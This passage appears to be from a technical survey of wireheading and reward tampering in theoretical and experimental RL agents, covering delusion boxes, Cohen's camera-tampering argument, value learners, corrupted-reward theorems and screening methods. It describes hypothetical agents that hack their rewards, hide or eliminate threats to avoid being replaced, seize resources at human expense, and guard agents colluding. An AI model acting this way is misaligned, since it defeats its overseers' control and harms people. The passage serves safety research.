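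The knowledge-seeking agent wants ρ(h) to be as low as possible a fixed number of steps ahead, so it looks for observations that rule out many hypotheses. The box helps little with this because the agent wrote the program and learns nothing from its output. Suppose environments with a box have a total weight of 0.2 and the true environment has a weight of 0.01. If the agent keeps the box running, every environment with a box fits what it sees, so ρ(h) cannot fall below 0.2. If it looks at the world, ρ(h) can fall towards 0.01.

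| Agent | What it programs the box to produce | What it still sees of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based | A reward of 1 at every step | Everything except the true reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal reached | Nothing while the box is running |
| Prediction-seeking | A predictable sequence | Nothing while the box is running |
| Knowledge-seeking | Nothing, most of the time | Everything |

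Ring and Orseau argue only that the knowledge-seeking agent will not use the box consistently. Their argument covers a version that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Hibbard adds that the argument holds only if the box cannot generate random observations. A box that could toss coins would attract the agent. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses has a probability of 2^(−100), so the agent would score well by watching them.

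Something similar happens to agents that computers can run. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yuri Burda and colleagues gave a curious agent a television that showed noise and an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, though some agents still learned the task.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence because it behaves as its designers intended. It does so only if they intended it to seek knowledge. A knowledge-seeking robot might study the coffee spill, but it has no reason to mop it up and might spill more coffee to learn from the result. Hibbard also rejects this solution as too specialised. He wants his model-based utility functions to prevent self-delusion in agents with many different purposes.

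### From maximising reward to surviving

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-based agent with a person who takes drugs, but point out that the agent can still reason and perceive the world. It has to alter only the reward it observes, so it can keep watching for threats to its supply of reward.

So far, nothing in the environment can harm the agent. Ring and Orseau therefore move the agent's program into the inner environment, where other things can read and rewrite it, although an infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs it. They say an agent survives as long as its original program remains intact. They define a survival agent as one that gets a utility of 1 at each step if it has survived and 0 otherwise.

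In a special case, the environment can replace the reward-based agent with only one other program, a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to produce 0. The altered reward also leaves room in each observation for true information about the world. An optimal reward-based agent sets the box to produce 1 at every step, so it receives 1 as long as its program is intact and 0 once the simpleton has replaced it. Its utility and behaviour are then the same as the survival agent's.

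Suppose the cleaning robot plans 100 steps ahead and has already set its box to 1. If it spends the time locked in a cupboard, nobody can reach its program, and it collects a total reward of 100. If it mops, there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody will replace its program after 50 steps, so it expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95. The state of the floor affects neither total, so the robot goes into the cupboard.

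Ring and Orseau think the result extends to the real world, where reward-based agents could behave like survival agents under reasonable circumstances. But the result depends heavily on what the simpleton, the replacement program, does. If it left the box set to 1, the reward would continue, and the original agent would have no reason to resist. The agent therefore protects its program only because it expects a replacement to stop the reward. That expectation is reasonable if its owners replace it because it has been rewarding itself.

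A survival agent can also stop exploring too early, as AIXI can with a badly chosen universal machine. If the survival agent considers an action likely enough to delete its program for one step, it will never try that action again, even if the action has become safe.

The outcome for the other agents is less clear. A goal-seeking agent may look for a safe place before deluding itself, and Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Or it might pursue its goal honestly, because it cannot watch for danger while the box is replacing its observations. The prediction-seeking agent has the same difficulty, because information that could keep it alive will also cause prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent becomes more timid, since it has to stay intact to keep learning, but it does not turn into a survival agent, because staying intact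 teaches it nothing by itself.

The outside computer is still unrealistic. In a later paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring removed it and let the environment compute the agent. In one of their examples, the environment is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, and the agent is a patch of those cells. Its utility is 1 as long as a pattern called its heart remains intact. Orseau and Ring note that the utility could instead be the number of cells that are on in the whole grid, which would make it a function of the world rather than of the agent's observations. The agent's program need not contain this utility function, because the designers can use the function to choose the program before the agent starts.

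### What past rewards cannot tell an agent

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent is already confident that it can alter its observations. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would have a reason to find out whether it can. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

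He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which truly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The example removes the problem of specifying the goal, because the displayed number is correct by assumption. But the agent has to work out where its reward comes from, and at least two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

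(a) The reward is the number on the display.

(b) The reward is the number that the camera sees.

Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the display is further from the agent than the camera. The two numbers have always been the same, so past rewards cannot favour either hypothesis. If the agent initially gave the display hypothesis a probability of 0.9, it still gives it 0.9 after a million rewards.

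To test the hypotheses, the agent can put a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the display shows 0.6. It receives 1, which refutes the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the display. No experiment can refute the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera sees, because the reward always arrives through the camera. The designers hoped that the agent would treat the number as information about the world, but it has correctly concluded that its reward depends only on what the camera sees.

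Whether the test is worth running depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step under either hypothesis, running the test forfeits 0.6 in total, and the agent could earn 1 per step with the paper if the camera hypothesis is true. If the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and has 1,000 steps left, the test has an expected benefit of 0.1 × 0.4 × 999, or about 40. With five steps left, the expected benefit is only 0.16, which is less than the 0.6 forfeited, so the agent does better to keep working.

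A sheet of paper does not secure the reward for long, since people will take it down and probably switch the agent off. Cohen therefore expects a sufficiently advanced agent to take control of anything that could interfere with the camera. It would never have a reason to stop acquiring resources, because it could always use more to make the reward slightly safer, for instance by deflecting a comet. The University of Oxford's account of the work describes a competition for energy that could leave people with none to grow food.

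### Six assumptions and their critics

Cohen lists six assumptions behind this conclusion and says where some of them could fail.

| | Assumption | An agent for which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | One that is not trying to maximise reward |
| 2 | It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | One that judges plans pessimistically |
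| 3 | It does not start with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis | One that knows only chess |
| 4 | It can test the hypotheses cheaply | One that plans only a few steps ahead |
| 5 | With enough possible actions, it can probably gain lasting control of its reward | One with very few possible actions |
| 6 | It can beat a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible | One no more capable than the people who oppose it |

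The first four lead the agent to test the hypotheses and conclude that its reward comes from the camera. The last two imply that this conclusion leads to catastrophe. Cohen does not expect a weaker agent to cause a smaller disaster, because if it did anything that looked bad, people would switch it off and it would lose its future rewards. If he is right, good behaviour from a weaker agent is poor evidence about what a stronger one would do.

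Critics, including Alex Turner, mostly dispute the first assumption. They hold that training uses reward to select an agent, and that the agent need not aim at reward. The interviewer compares this to breeding from the best dog in each litter, which can produce dogs that do tricks without knowing they were part of a breeding programme. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to work out what raises the score, and then do that. He also thinks it implausible that an agent could collect reward far better than any person without trying to.

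His example shows that some tasks require an agent to learn from a score what it should be doing, but not that the agent would care more about the number that reaches its processor than about the game. Cohen describes an agent that only wants to win at chess as one that is convinced that reward comes from winning. The disagreement is then about the third assumption, and whether training would produce an agent with so strong a bias. He grants that it would for chess, since a world containing only a chessboard is much simpler than one that also contains a computer simulating the board. But an agent that works in the real world needs to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

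One of the interviewers suggests teaching the agent the difference by holding up sheets of paper with numbers on them during training and telling it that those numbers do not count. Cohen answers that a person has to send this correction somehow, such as by pressing a button, so the camera hypothesis can be revised to "the reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button", which fits the new data just as well. He thinks enough such corrections might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and he would like researchers to find out.

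*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent for which the second assumption fails. The agent values each plan at the lowest reward predicted by any model it considers plausible. Tampering might earn 1 if the camera hypothesis is true but would earn very little if the display hypothesis is true, so the agent gives it the lower value. If honest work earns 0.6 under both hypotheses, the agent works and never runs the test. The same rule will presumably also stop it from trying some useful things that nobody has tried before.

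Another proposal is to have other advanced agents stand guard. Cohen doubts this would help, because the guards would have the same reason to seize their own rewards, and a more capable agent could offer to help them do so. The objection applies only to guards that satisfy the first four assumptions.

### Tampering when it does not pay

These arguments all concern agents that find the best plan for the utility they have. Metoyer tested whether a standard learning algorithm would tamper when the best plan was still to do the task. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small simulated world. They received up to 1 for succeeding, plus a reward for relieving three artificial needs, based on the kind of homeostatic reward that Keramati and Gutkin proposed. This extra reward could not exceed 0.75 per episode, because an agent cannot relieve more need than it starts with.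 In some runs, the agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero.

An agent that failed the task could therefore earn at most 0.75, however often it pressed the reset. In all 200 layouts of the world that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the reset once or twice and completing the task. Yet agents with the reset learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They kept choosing their actions almost at random, and did not become skilled at tampering either. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, they solved the task in 3 of 20 runs, and raising the penalty to 0.1 led them to solve it in every run.

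The experiments used small worlds and a single learning algorithm, and Metoyer made the comparison with the best plan only after finishing them. Even so, the results complicate the case for capping rewards so that agents gain little by tampering, because the cap worked as intended on the best plan but the agents never learned that plan.

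## Agents that treat reward as evidence about what to value

When the supervisor presses the reward button, she means to tell the robot something about the floor. Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that a reward-based agent cannot treat the reward as information about the floor. He wrote that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not a human goal. Designers can arrange for reward to arrive when the floor is clean, but the agent will then clean only to get reward, and will stop if it finds a better way to get it. Dewey therefore proposed two replacements for the agent's formula.

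### Dewey's two agents

Let h be the history so far and h′ a complete history that continues it to the last step, m. A reward-based agent without discounting chooses the action a that maximises

Σ ρ(h′ | ha) (r₁ + … + rₘ), summed over complete histories h′

Dewey's observation-utility maximiser puts any function of the history in place of the rewards:

Σ ρ(h′ | ha) u(h′)

The robot with the camera utility is an agent of this kind, so the replacement alone does not prevent tampering. It also requires the designer to write down in advance everything that matters.

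Dewey's second agent, the value learner, starts with a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule, P(u | h′), for how probable each one is in the light of a history. It maximises

Σ ρ(h′ | ha) Σᵤ P(u | h′) u(h′)

*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on Dewey's proposal, gives the example of a drone that delivers a sandwich to either your home or your workplace. The correct utility function depends on where you are, so the drone should change its utility function when it finds out.

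Suppose the cleaning robot finds a pile of papers on the floor. It assigns probability 0.7 to a utility function on which the papers are rubbish and 0.3 to one on which they matter. Then the supervisor picks up a sheet and reads it. Under the robot's rule, she would do this with probability 0.2 if the papers were rubbish and 0.8 if they mattered. The weights on the two utility functions become 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, or 0.37 and 0.63 after rescaling.

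| Action | Utility if rubbish | Utility if they matter | Expected utility before | Expected utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the papers away | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Stack them on the desk | 0.4 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The robot would have thrown the papers away, but now it stacks them. It also had a reason to wait for the supervisor. Acting after she has looked at the pile is worth about 0.86, averaged over what she might do, compared with 0.70 for acting at once.

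A value learner is mathematically an observation-utility maximiser whose utility function is the weighted average Σᵤ P(u | h′) u(h′). Its goals therefore depend on the rule P(u | h′), which Dewey leaves to the designer. The rule uses the evidence that will exist at the end of the history, and the agent's actions help determine that evidence.

### Value reinforcement learning

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter use the reward signal as evidence about what to value. The agent sees a reward r, which matches the principal's inner reward unless the agent has interfered with its sensor. To keep the mathematics simple, Everitt and Hutter have the agent take one action and receive one reward.

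The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, B, covers what will happen: B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor then reads r. The second, C, covers what the principal values. Each candidate utility function has a weight C(u), and C(r | s) is the combined weight of the candidates that assign r to state s. On seeing r, the agent discards every candidate that assigns a different number to s and rescales the rest. The value of an action is

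V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s), summed over s, r and u

Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent behaves exactly like a reward-based agent. After it sees a reward r, every remaining candidate utility function assigns r to the current state, so the agent's expected utility is r.

Their example is a chess program that can either reach a neutral position or lose. It has two candidate utility functions, both of which assign 0 to the neutral position. The true one has a weight of 2/3 and assigns −1 to losing. The other has a weight of 1/3 and assigns 1 to losing. If the program loses on purpose and fixes its sensor to read 1, the reading rules out the true function and leaves all the weight on the other. This plan therefore has a value of 1, while the neutral position has a value of 0, so the program chooses to lose.

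The remedy is to allow only actions that satisfy a consistency condition:

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to

The condition requires the reading that the agent expects from its sensor to match what it expects the principal to think. If a program fixes its sensor at 1 and loses, it expects with certainty to read 1 but sees only a 1/3 chance that the principal values losing at 1, so the condition forbids this action. Everitt and Hutter assume that the two sets of beliefs agree whenever the sensor is intact and that at least one action meets the condition.

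Their theorem says that for the permitted actions, the value reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s), summed over s and u

If B(r | s) equals C(r | s), the agent's weights after seeing the reward must average out to its weights before, so r drops out of the formula and the agent gains nothing by altering it. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the program prefers the neutral position.

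The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't make you more confident that there is milk, but seeing some should. They adapt the idea from conservation of expected ethics, a principle they credit to Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015).

The condition is practical because the agent only compares two probabilities, so designers don't have to list the ways it might tamper. But some tampering passes the test. In the neutral position, a sensor stuck at 0 passes because both candidates predict 0. If the two candidates had equal weights, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would also pass, and the program would then learn the opposite of the truth. Everitt and Hutter accept that an agent might delude itself by accident, but they expect this to be rare when the agent has no incentive to do so.

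A more serious problem arises if the pool includes a utility function that values whatever the sensor reads. This candidate is consistent with every possible reward, accurate or not, so no evidence can count against it. It is another form of Cohen's camera hypothesis. Everitt and Hutter suggest that this candidate may be harmless if its initial weight is small enough.

They tested the theory on a toy problem with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. The sensor could be honest, reverse the sign of the reward, always read −3 or always read 3. There were seven possible rewards and ten candidate utility functions. The reward-based agent always chose a state in which the sensor read 3. The value reinforcement learner kept to permitted actions, and under most parameter settings the honest sensor was the only one permitted. The agents could move to any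 state and knew what each setting did, so the experiment is more a check of the algebra than a test of whether the method would work in a robot.

### When the reward is already corrupt

Everitt and Hutter assume that rewards are accurate unless the agent interferes with them. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) drop this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They ask whether an agent can learn to pursue the true reward when the observed reward in any state might be false. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

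Without further assumptions, the robot can't tell whether its reward readings are correct. Suppose it reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Both readings may be correct, or both may be reversed. The robot's experience is the same in either case, so it spends the same fraction f of its time in the shower. Its average true reward per step is f if the readings are correct and 1 − f if they are reversed. At least one of these values is no more than 0.5, whereas a robot that knew the truth would earn 1.

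The general theorem uses the same mirror image, because every possible true reward function has an opposite that would produce the same readings under a different pattern of corruption. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the facts. Every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier by assuming that designers guarantee some states are safe, that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt, and that the agent can move freely in a world with plenty of reward. An agent that maximises observed reward can still miss nearly all the true reward it could have earned, and so can one that uses observed reward only as evidence of true reward. With n risky states, the long-run regret of both can reach 1 − 1/n per step, which is 0.9 when n is 10. The second agent visits every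 state but cannot tell which readings are false, so it settles where it expects the highest true reward, and that state may be corrupt.

This is a worst case. By definition, the second agent maximizes expected true reward under its own beliefs, so it will do well if those beliefs are roughly right about where corruption occurs. But the result shows that treating reward as evidence is not enough to make an agent safe.

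### Cross-checking the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so if the shower breaks the sensor, no other reading can expose the error. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if the agent can also learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. Their simplest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state gives false readings:

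| Feedback | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | Possible true rewards (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other answer would mean that both states gave false readings. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can check each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. When q is two, five states are enough, because at least three of the five readings will be true and the majority will be correct.

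Several kinds of feedback could work like this. A robot could hear stories, which describe what is good in many situations, or receive a careful human evaluation back in the laboratory. Watching a person act is a borderline case because the person's choices mostly reveal the value of nearby states. Everitt and colleagues construct an example in which an agent misreads everything a person does in one state as a wish to be there, so it concludes that the state is valuable and stays.

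The result holds only if the errors depend on the agent's location. If the supervisor wrongly believes that a rug removes a spill, she will give the same wrong answer in the kitchen and in the laboratory, and a majority vote will confirm it. The theorem also assumes that the corruption never changes and that the agent always knows which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when an agent can build itself a delusion box.

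If cross-checking is impossible, they suggest a quantilising agent, which chooses at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. They tested it in a small grid with four tiles truly worth 0.9 and one tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. After a million steps, a standard learning algorithm had an average observed reward of 0.92 and an average true reward of 0.009. With a threshold of 0.8, the quantilising agent had about the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77. With only one good tile, its true reward fell to 0.05, because choosing at random works only when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

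### Steering the evidence

An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother. It would do so even if asking her took a point off its score for either career, because 9 is more than 1.

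They call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of actions can change the average of what it expects to learn. A stronger requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that facts about the environment settle the reward function and the agent can only discover them:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over environments μ

Here the history h is evidence about which environment μ the agent is in, and the environment determines the probability of each reward function R. In the child's case, the process is uninfluenceable if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one then reveals the same fact.

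Everitt and Hutter's condition keeps the average fixed, which prevents rigging in their one-step setting. Armstrong and colleagues show that this is not always enough. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is not riggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

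Their solution is to base the goal on what would have happened if the agent had behaved in some default way. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write on a note in an envelope in an hour can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to the reward the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, forging the note does not increase that reward.

They compared the two approaches in a small grid where the agent could visit either parent, pick up money as a banker, or pick up a stethoscope as a doctor. Each move subtracted 0.1 from the agent's reward. The mother's answer was defined as correct, and the counterfactual agent followed the answer she would have given.

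| What the parents say | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | True reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

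In the second row, the agent knows what its parents would say and avoids asking. Until it asks, it counts both careers equally, so the money is worth half of 10.

The counterfactual method requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues expect that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, so these definitions have to be fixed before it starts. Dewey's value learner was supposed to spare designers from specifying the goal in advance, but they now have to specify how the agent learns it.

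### Where the rule comes from

Value reinforcement learning reduces the designer's task to choosing the initial weights C(u). Everitt and Hutter show how to calculate them from the agent's existing predictions in a few states where the sensor is known to be accurate. Each state gives one equation for every possible reward, and in their experiment two well-chosen states were enough to recover the weights of all ten candidate utility functions. Someone still had to supply those candidates and guarantee that the sensor was accurate in the two states.

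Inverse reinforcement learning instead learns from what people do, by working out which reward function would explain their behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that this treats a person's reward function as their utility function. In people, finding an experience good or bad is different from valuing an outcome, and the paper argues that a value learner must also represent why somebody values something. This matters because two people who make the same choice for different reasons may want different things when circumstances change.

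Recent algorithms for noisy rewards derive their rule for interpreting rewards from a model of the noise. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work showing that a learner can correct corrupted rewards if it can estimate how the corruption works. For example, an automatic checker might give 10 per cent of failures a reward of 1 instead of 0, and 20 per cent of successes a reward of 0 instead of 1. The learner can then replace each reward r with (r − 0.1)/0.7, which averages 1 for successes and 0 for failures.

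A learner may not need to know the error rates. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) notes that if the true rewards do not vary randomly and most readings are uncorrupted, the median reading eventually matches the true reward. In an experiment in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026), the feedback was reversed in about 30 per cent of episodes. The learner never saw the true reward, but its average reward reached about 0.7, close to the best possible average of 0.729.

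These methods work because the agent has no control over the errors. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), for instance, assumes that each reading is corrupt with a fixed probability, although an adversary may choose the false value. A robot that holds down its own button corrupts every reading, so the median of a thousand readings is still a false 1. Africa and Ting therefore separate wireheading from other failures of reward. They think designers should respond to a badly specified reward by specifying it better, and to wireheading by building agents that cannot gain control of their reward signals.

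### When every candidate is wrong

A value learner can find the right utility function only if that function is among its candidates. Suppose the supervisor wants the robot to keep this month's papers and throw out older ones, but the robot still considers only two candidates, one on which all papers are rubbish and one on which all papers matter. Over time she reads 30 piles and ignores 20. Under the robot's rule, each pile she reads multiplies the odds that papers matter by four, and each pile she ignores divides them by four. The odds started at 3 to 7, so they are now about 450,000 to 1. The robot is almost certain of something false, keeps every old newspaper, and has little reason to keep watching her.

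More evidence makes this robot more confident without making it more accurate. Value reinforcement learning can fail more abruptly, because a candidate has to predict the reward exactly. If no candidate assigns the observed number to the state, the updating formula divides by zero. Everitt and Hutter ask but do not answer what happens if no set of weights fits the agent's predictions, and whether an approximation would be good enough.

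A large enough pool might include the right function, but it would also include more wrong functions that fit the evidence, such as the one that values the sensor's reading. The forum post *What is ambitious value learning?* lists two further problems that arise in practice. An agent may act on its estimate of the utility function before the estimate has settled, and an estimate that was good in familiar situations may fail in new ones.

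### Screening new rewards

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes an agent that needs no explicit pool of candidates. The agent first learns to predict rewards, using data that contain no tampering. When it later receives a reward that differs noticeably from its prediction, it trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without it. It then estimates how well each copy would do by the agent's current standards, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it would do worse.

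In one test world, diamonds earn 1 per step and rocks earn −1, but flipping a switch changes the observed reward for rocks to 10. An ordinary learner flips the switch and collects rocks. The screening agent predicts that learning from the new reward would make it collect rocks. It currently regards that as bad, so it ignores the reward.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. Agents trained with it reached a final performance comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward, while agents using the same learning algorithms without screening exploited the false rewards. In the robot tasks, the screened agents also improved on what they had learned from the initial data, so the screening did not stop them from learning.

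They prove that if the agent's estimates of true performance are never wrong by more than ε, the copy trained on an accepted experience will be at most 2ε worse than the other. Nothing guarantees that ε is small. The agent also needs initial data that show what the task is without showing how to cheat. For the robot tasks, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the false reward. For the grid worlds, the researchers had to build safe versions without the means of cheating.

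The screening also depends on accurately predicting what each copy would do to the world. Most of the experiments made this prediction with the simulator's true rules. In another grid world, the agent waters tomatoes, and stepping onto a bucket makes every tomato look watered. Opryshko and colleagues gave this agent a model of the world that correctly predicted which tomatoes were watered even when the agent stepped onto the bucket.

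## Agents that compute utility from a learned model of the world

Unlike the tomato-watering agent, an agent in an unfamiliar building would have to learn its model of the world. Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent should infer a model from its whole history of actions and observations, then compute its utility from what the model implies about the state of the world. Designers often define utility this way when they have programmed the model themselves, but Hibbard considered the idea new for agents that learn their models.

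### Choosing a model

AIXI keeps every program that matches its history. Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable one:

λ(h) = the program q that maximises P(h | q) ρ(q)

Here ρ(q) = 2^(−|q|) is the probability, before any evidence, of a program q that is |q| bits long. P(h | q) is the probability that the program would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions. Hibbard lets the programs make random choices because a single program can then describe a world that involves chance, which would otherwise take a weighted collection of deterministic programs.

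One of his illustrations is a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. It produces the sequence 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Suppose the only alternative is a program three bits shorter that outputs 1 and 0 with equal probability, which produces the same sequence with probability 0.125. The shorter program starts with eight times the weight, so the agent chooses it. After 30 observations, of which 24 are 1s, the longer program gives the data about 320 times the probability that the shorter one does, and the agent switches to it.

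Nobody knows an algorithm that always finds the best program, so a real agent would have to search a limited set. Hibbard shows that a computer can then calculate the agent's utility function in finite time, which is impossible for a utility function based on AIXI's full set of programs.

### Averaging over hidden states

The second formula turns the model into a utility function. Writing q for the chosen program,

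u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z), summed over z

where z is one possible history of the model's internal states, including those that the agent has never observed. The function u_q gives a utility to each of these histories, and the agent averages them according to how probable they are. The room utility from the cleaning example works like this. After the robot turns its camera to the wall, its model gives a probability of 0.9 to a clean floor, worth 1, and 0.1 to a dirty one, worth 0, so its utility is 0.9.

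The history h includes the agent's actions as well as its observations, so if the robot has switched on a delusion box, it can use the model to account for this when interpreting the images that follow. Hibbard therefore sees no conflict with Ring and Orseau's argument that reward-based and goal-seeking agents will delude themselves, since those agents compute utility from observations alone.

### Training and matching

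An agent cannot use the second formula until it has a model. Hibbard has the agent use a training utility function, which makes it explore and learn, until step M, and then switch to its mature utility function. Designers could choose M from experience with similar environments, or the agent could switch once its predictions were accurate enough. In many real settings the agent would have to keep learning after M, perhaps by alternating between the two functions.

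Hibbard suggests in his book that the training function could be that of a knowledge-seeking agent. This would make training in an office dangerous, because such an agent has no reason to avoid breaking things. Later in the book, he separates learning from acting. One system only observes and builds the model, while many simpler agents each talk to a single person and supply the actions that the observing system needs to learn from. Because each of these agents deals with only one person, none develops a model of human society.

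Designers must also write the utility function before the model exists, so they cannot refer to any part of it. Instead, they write a description, which the agent later matches to something in the model. Hibbard allows text, images, sounds, tables of numbers and almost anything else. One of his examples is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which requires the agent to find John Smith in its model and then his health. Hibbard assumes that the designers supply a matching algorithm and does not describe one. In the two examples he works through, the description is a phrase that fits exactly one variable.

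### Guessing a hidden coin toss

In the second example, the environment contains a variable s, which is either true or false. Two more variables, r and v, act as a counter:

- s keeps its value if r or v was true at the previous step, and otherwise takes a random value.
- r switches between true and false at every step.
- v is true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step.

If r and v both start false, they take four steps to become false together again, so s gets a random value once every four steps.

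The agent observes a single variable, o. Normally o equals s, but the agent can use its delusion box to set o to any value. The agent scores 1 whenever the guess it made at the previous step equals s.

During training, the agent can discover that s and o are different by overriding o for a step or two and then stopping. The old value comes back, so something other than o must have stored it. The utility function refers to "the environment variable that is observed", which the agent matches to s.

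| Step in the cycle | What happens to s | Chance of a correct guess, observing honestly | Chance of a correct guess, box always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes a random value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Stays the same | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Stays the same | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Stays the same | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Hibbard's conclusion that the agent will not delude itself holds if the agent must choose between always using the box and never using it. But the agent only needs to see s once per cycle, just after the toss. It could look at invented observations for the other three steps and still average 0.875. The utility function gives the agent no reason to use the box, and a reason to leave it off only when there is something to find out.

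### A variable that the agent never observes

In Hibbard's first example, the agent observes two variables and scores 1 when its action matches a third, which it cannot observe. It must first infer that the third variable exists. The two visible variables usually repeat a sequence of seven combinations, but two true-or-false variables have only four possible combinations, so their current values cannot determine the position in the sequence. If the agent overrides its observations for a few steps, the sequence usually continues afterwards as if there had been no override. A third variable in the environment is the shortest explanation. Hibbard wrote a program that tried 1,458 candidate explanations of about the same length, and only the true rules produced the sequence.

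The sequence has a 1 per cent chance of breaking at each step. An agent that is not watching will miss the break and then guess from the wrong place in the sequence. Hibbard's book gives an accuracy of 0.99 for an agent that keeps watching and 0.5 for one that keeps its box on. Under his rules, though, the watching agent can be right every time, because the hidden variable always copies the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier. In this example, even one step with the box on slightly lowers the agent's expected utility, so the agent never uses it.

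### When observing is useful

Hibbard argues that such an agent generally needs accurate estimates of the hidden state to get high utility, and needs observations to make those estimates. He notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world is an exception, because it can already predict everything and does not benefit from further observations. In his book, he responds that our universe is fundamentally random and no agent will ever predict it perfectly.

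The two examples connect accuracy to utility more closely than most tasks would. In both, the agent scores by guessing correctly, and its actions change only its own observations and score. A cleaning robot, by contrast, is supposed to make the floor clean. Suppose that one of two rooms has a spill, with equal probability, and that the robot has time to mop only one. Its utility is the probability that both floors end up clean. If it looks first, it mops the correct room and gets 1. If it programs a delusion box to show two clean rooms, its model attributes the images to the box, so it has to pick a room at random and expects 0.5. If it has time to mop both rooms, it expects 1 in either case, so leaving the box on doesn't reduce its utility.

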